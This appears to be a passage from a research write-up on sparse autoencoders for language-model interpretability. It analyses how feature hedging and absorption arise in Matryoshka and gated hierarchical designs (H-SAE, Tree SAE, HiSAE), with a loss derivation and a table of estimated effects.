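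Hedging may also explain why siblings in Costa and colleagues' Matryoshka autoencoder pointed partly away from each other. Suppose the "dog" vector contains 0.2 parts each of the corgi and greyhound details. On a corgi text, the "corgi" latent has to add the missing 0.8 parts of the corgi detail and cancel the 0.2 parts of the greyhound detail. The "greyhound" latent does the reverse on a greyhound text. The two latents' decoder vectors then have a cosine similarity of −0.47, even though the details themselves are perpendicular.

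Chanin and colleagues propose giving the shorter prefixes less weight in the loss. Absorption subtracts child features from a parent's encoder vector and hedging adds them, so with the right weight the two can cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the short prefix gave a nearly perfect dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B, they used five prefixes and multiplied the weight by a constant at each step towards the shortest. A constant of 0.75, which gives the shortest prefix a weight of about 0.32, gave better results on splitting and sparse probing than either equal weights or an ordinary autoencoder, and absorption stayed low. But removing spurious correlations worked better with larger constants, and they couldn't explain why. They also found that no single set of weights removes both absorption and hedging from every latent.

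### Hedging beneath a gate

Gated designs should face the same problem if their loss trains the top level to reconstruct the activation without the children, because the children are absent from that reconstruction whether or not a gate connects them to their parents. This is an inference from the loss functions, not a measured result. The H-SAE's loss includes a term for this top-level reconstruction with a weight of 0.1, and in a two-layer Tree SAE the corresponding term has the same weight as the full reconstruction.

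Extending the example above gives a rough idea of the effect. Add a child latent that fires only on corgis and supplies exactly what the parent leaves out. If the parents' own reconstruction term has weight $\beta$, "dog" occurs alone with probability $p$ and with the corgi detail with probability $q$, the loss is lowest when

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\beta q}{(1 + \beta)\,p}$$

The table shows how much corgi detail the "dog" vector then contains for each part of "dog".

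| Share of dog texts with the detail | No child latent | $\beta = 1$, as in the two-layer Tree SAE | $\beta = 0.1$, as in the H-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 75% | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.25 |

By this estimate, the H-SAE's small weight largely prevents hedging unless a child accompanies its parent most of the time. The Tree SAE is more vulnerable to hedging. With four layers, a layer-4 child of a layer-1 parent is missing from three of the four loss terms, which raises the first row's figure to 0.24. Layer 1 of that model also has only 1,536 latents, well within the range where Chanin and colleagues found severe hedging.

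Lowering the weight on the short prefix is safer with a gate than without one. In a flat dictionary, a lower weight lets absorption return, but a gated child can't fire without its parent, whatever the weight. The gate could therefore help indirectly by making a small weight practical. If the weight is too small, however, training does little to move the parent towards its children's concepts, and the parent may end up as an unrelated latent that only keeps the gate open. The HiSAE runs this risk because it has no short-prefix term.

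Cao and colleagues' reconstruction score can't help choose the weight, because hedging raises the score. In the 25% case, the "dog" latent's vector has a similarity of 0.71 with the direction of a whole corgi when the latent is pure, and 0.81 when it is hedged at $\beta = 1$. So some of the Tree SAE's success on that test could come from parents that contain too much of their children. Chanin and colleagues' procedure would check for this more directly. A researcher could add new children beneath the parents of a trained Tree SAE, continue training, and measure how far the parents' decoder vectors move along the new directions.
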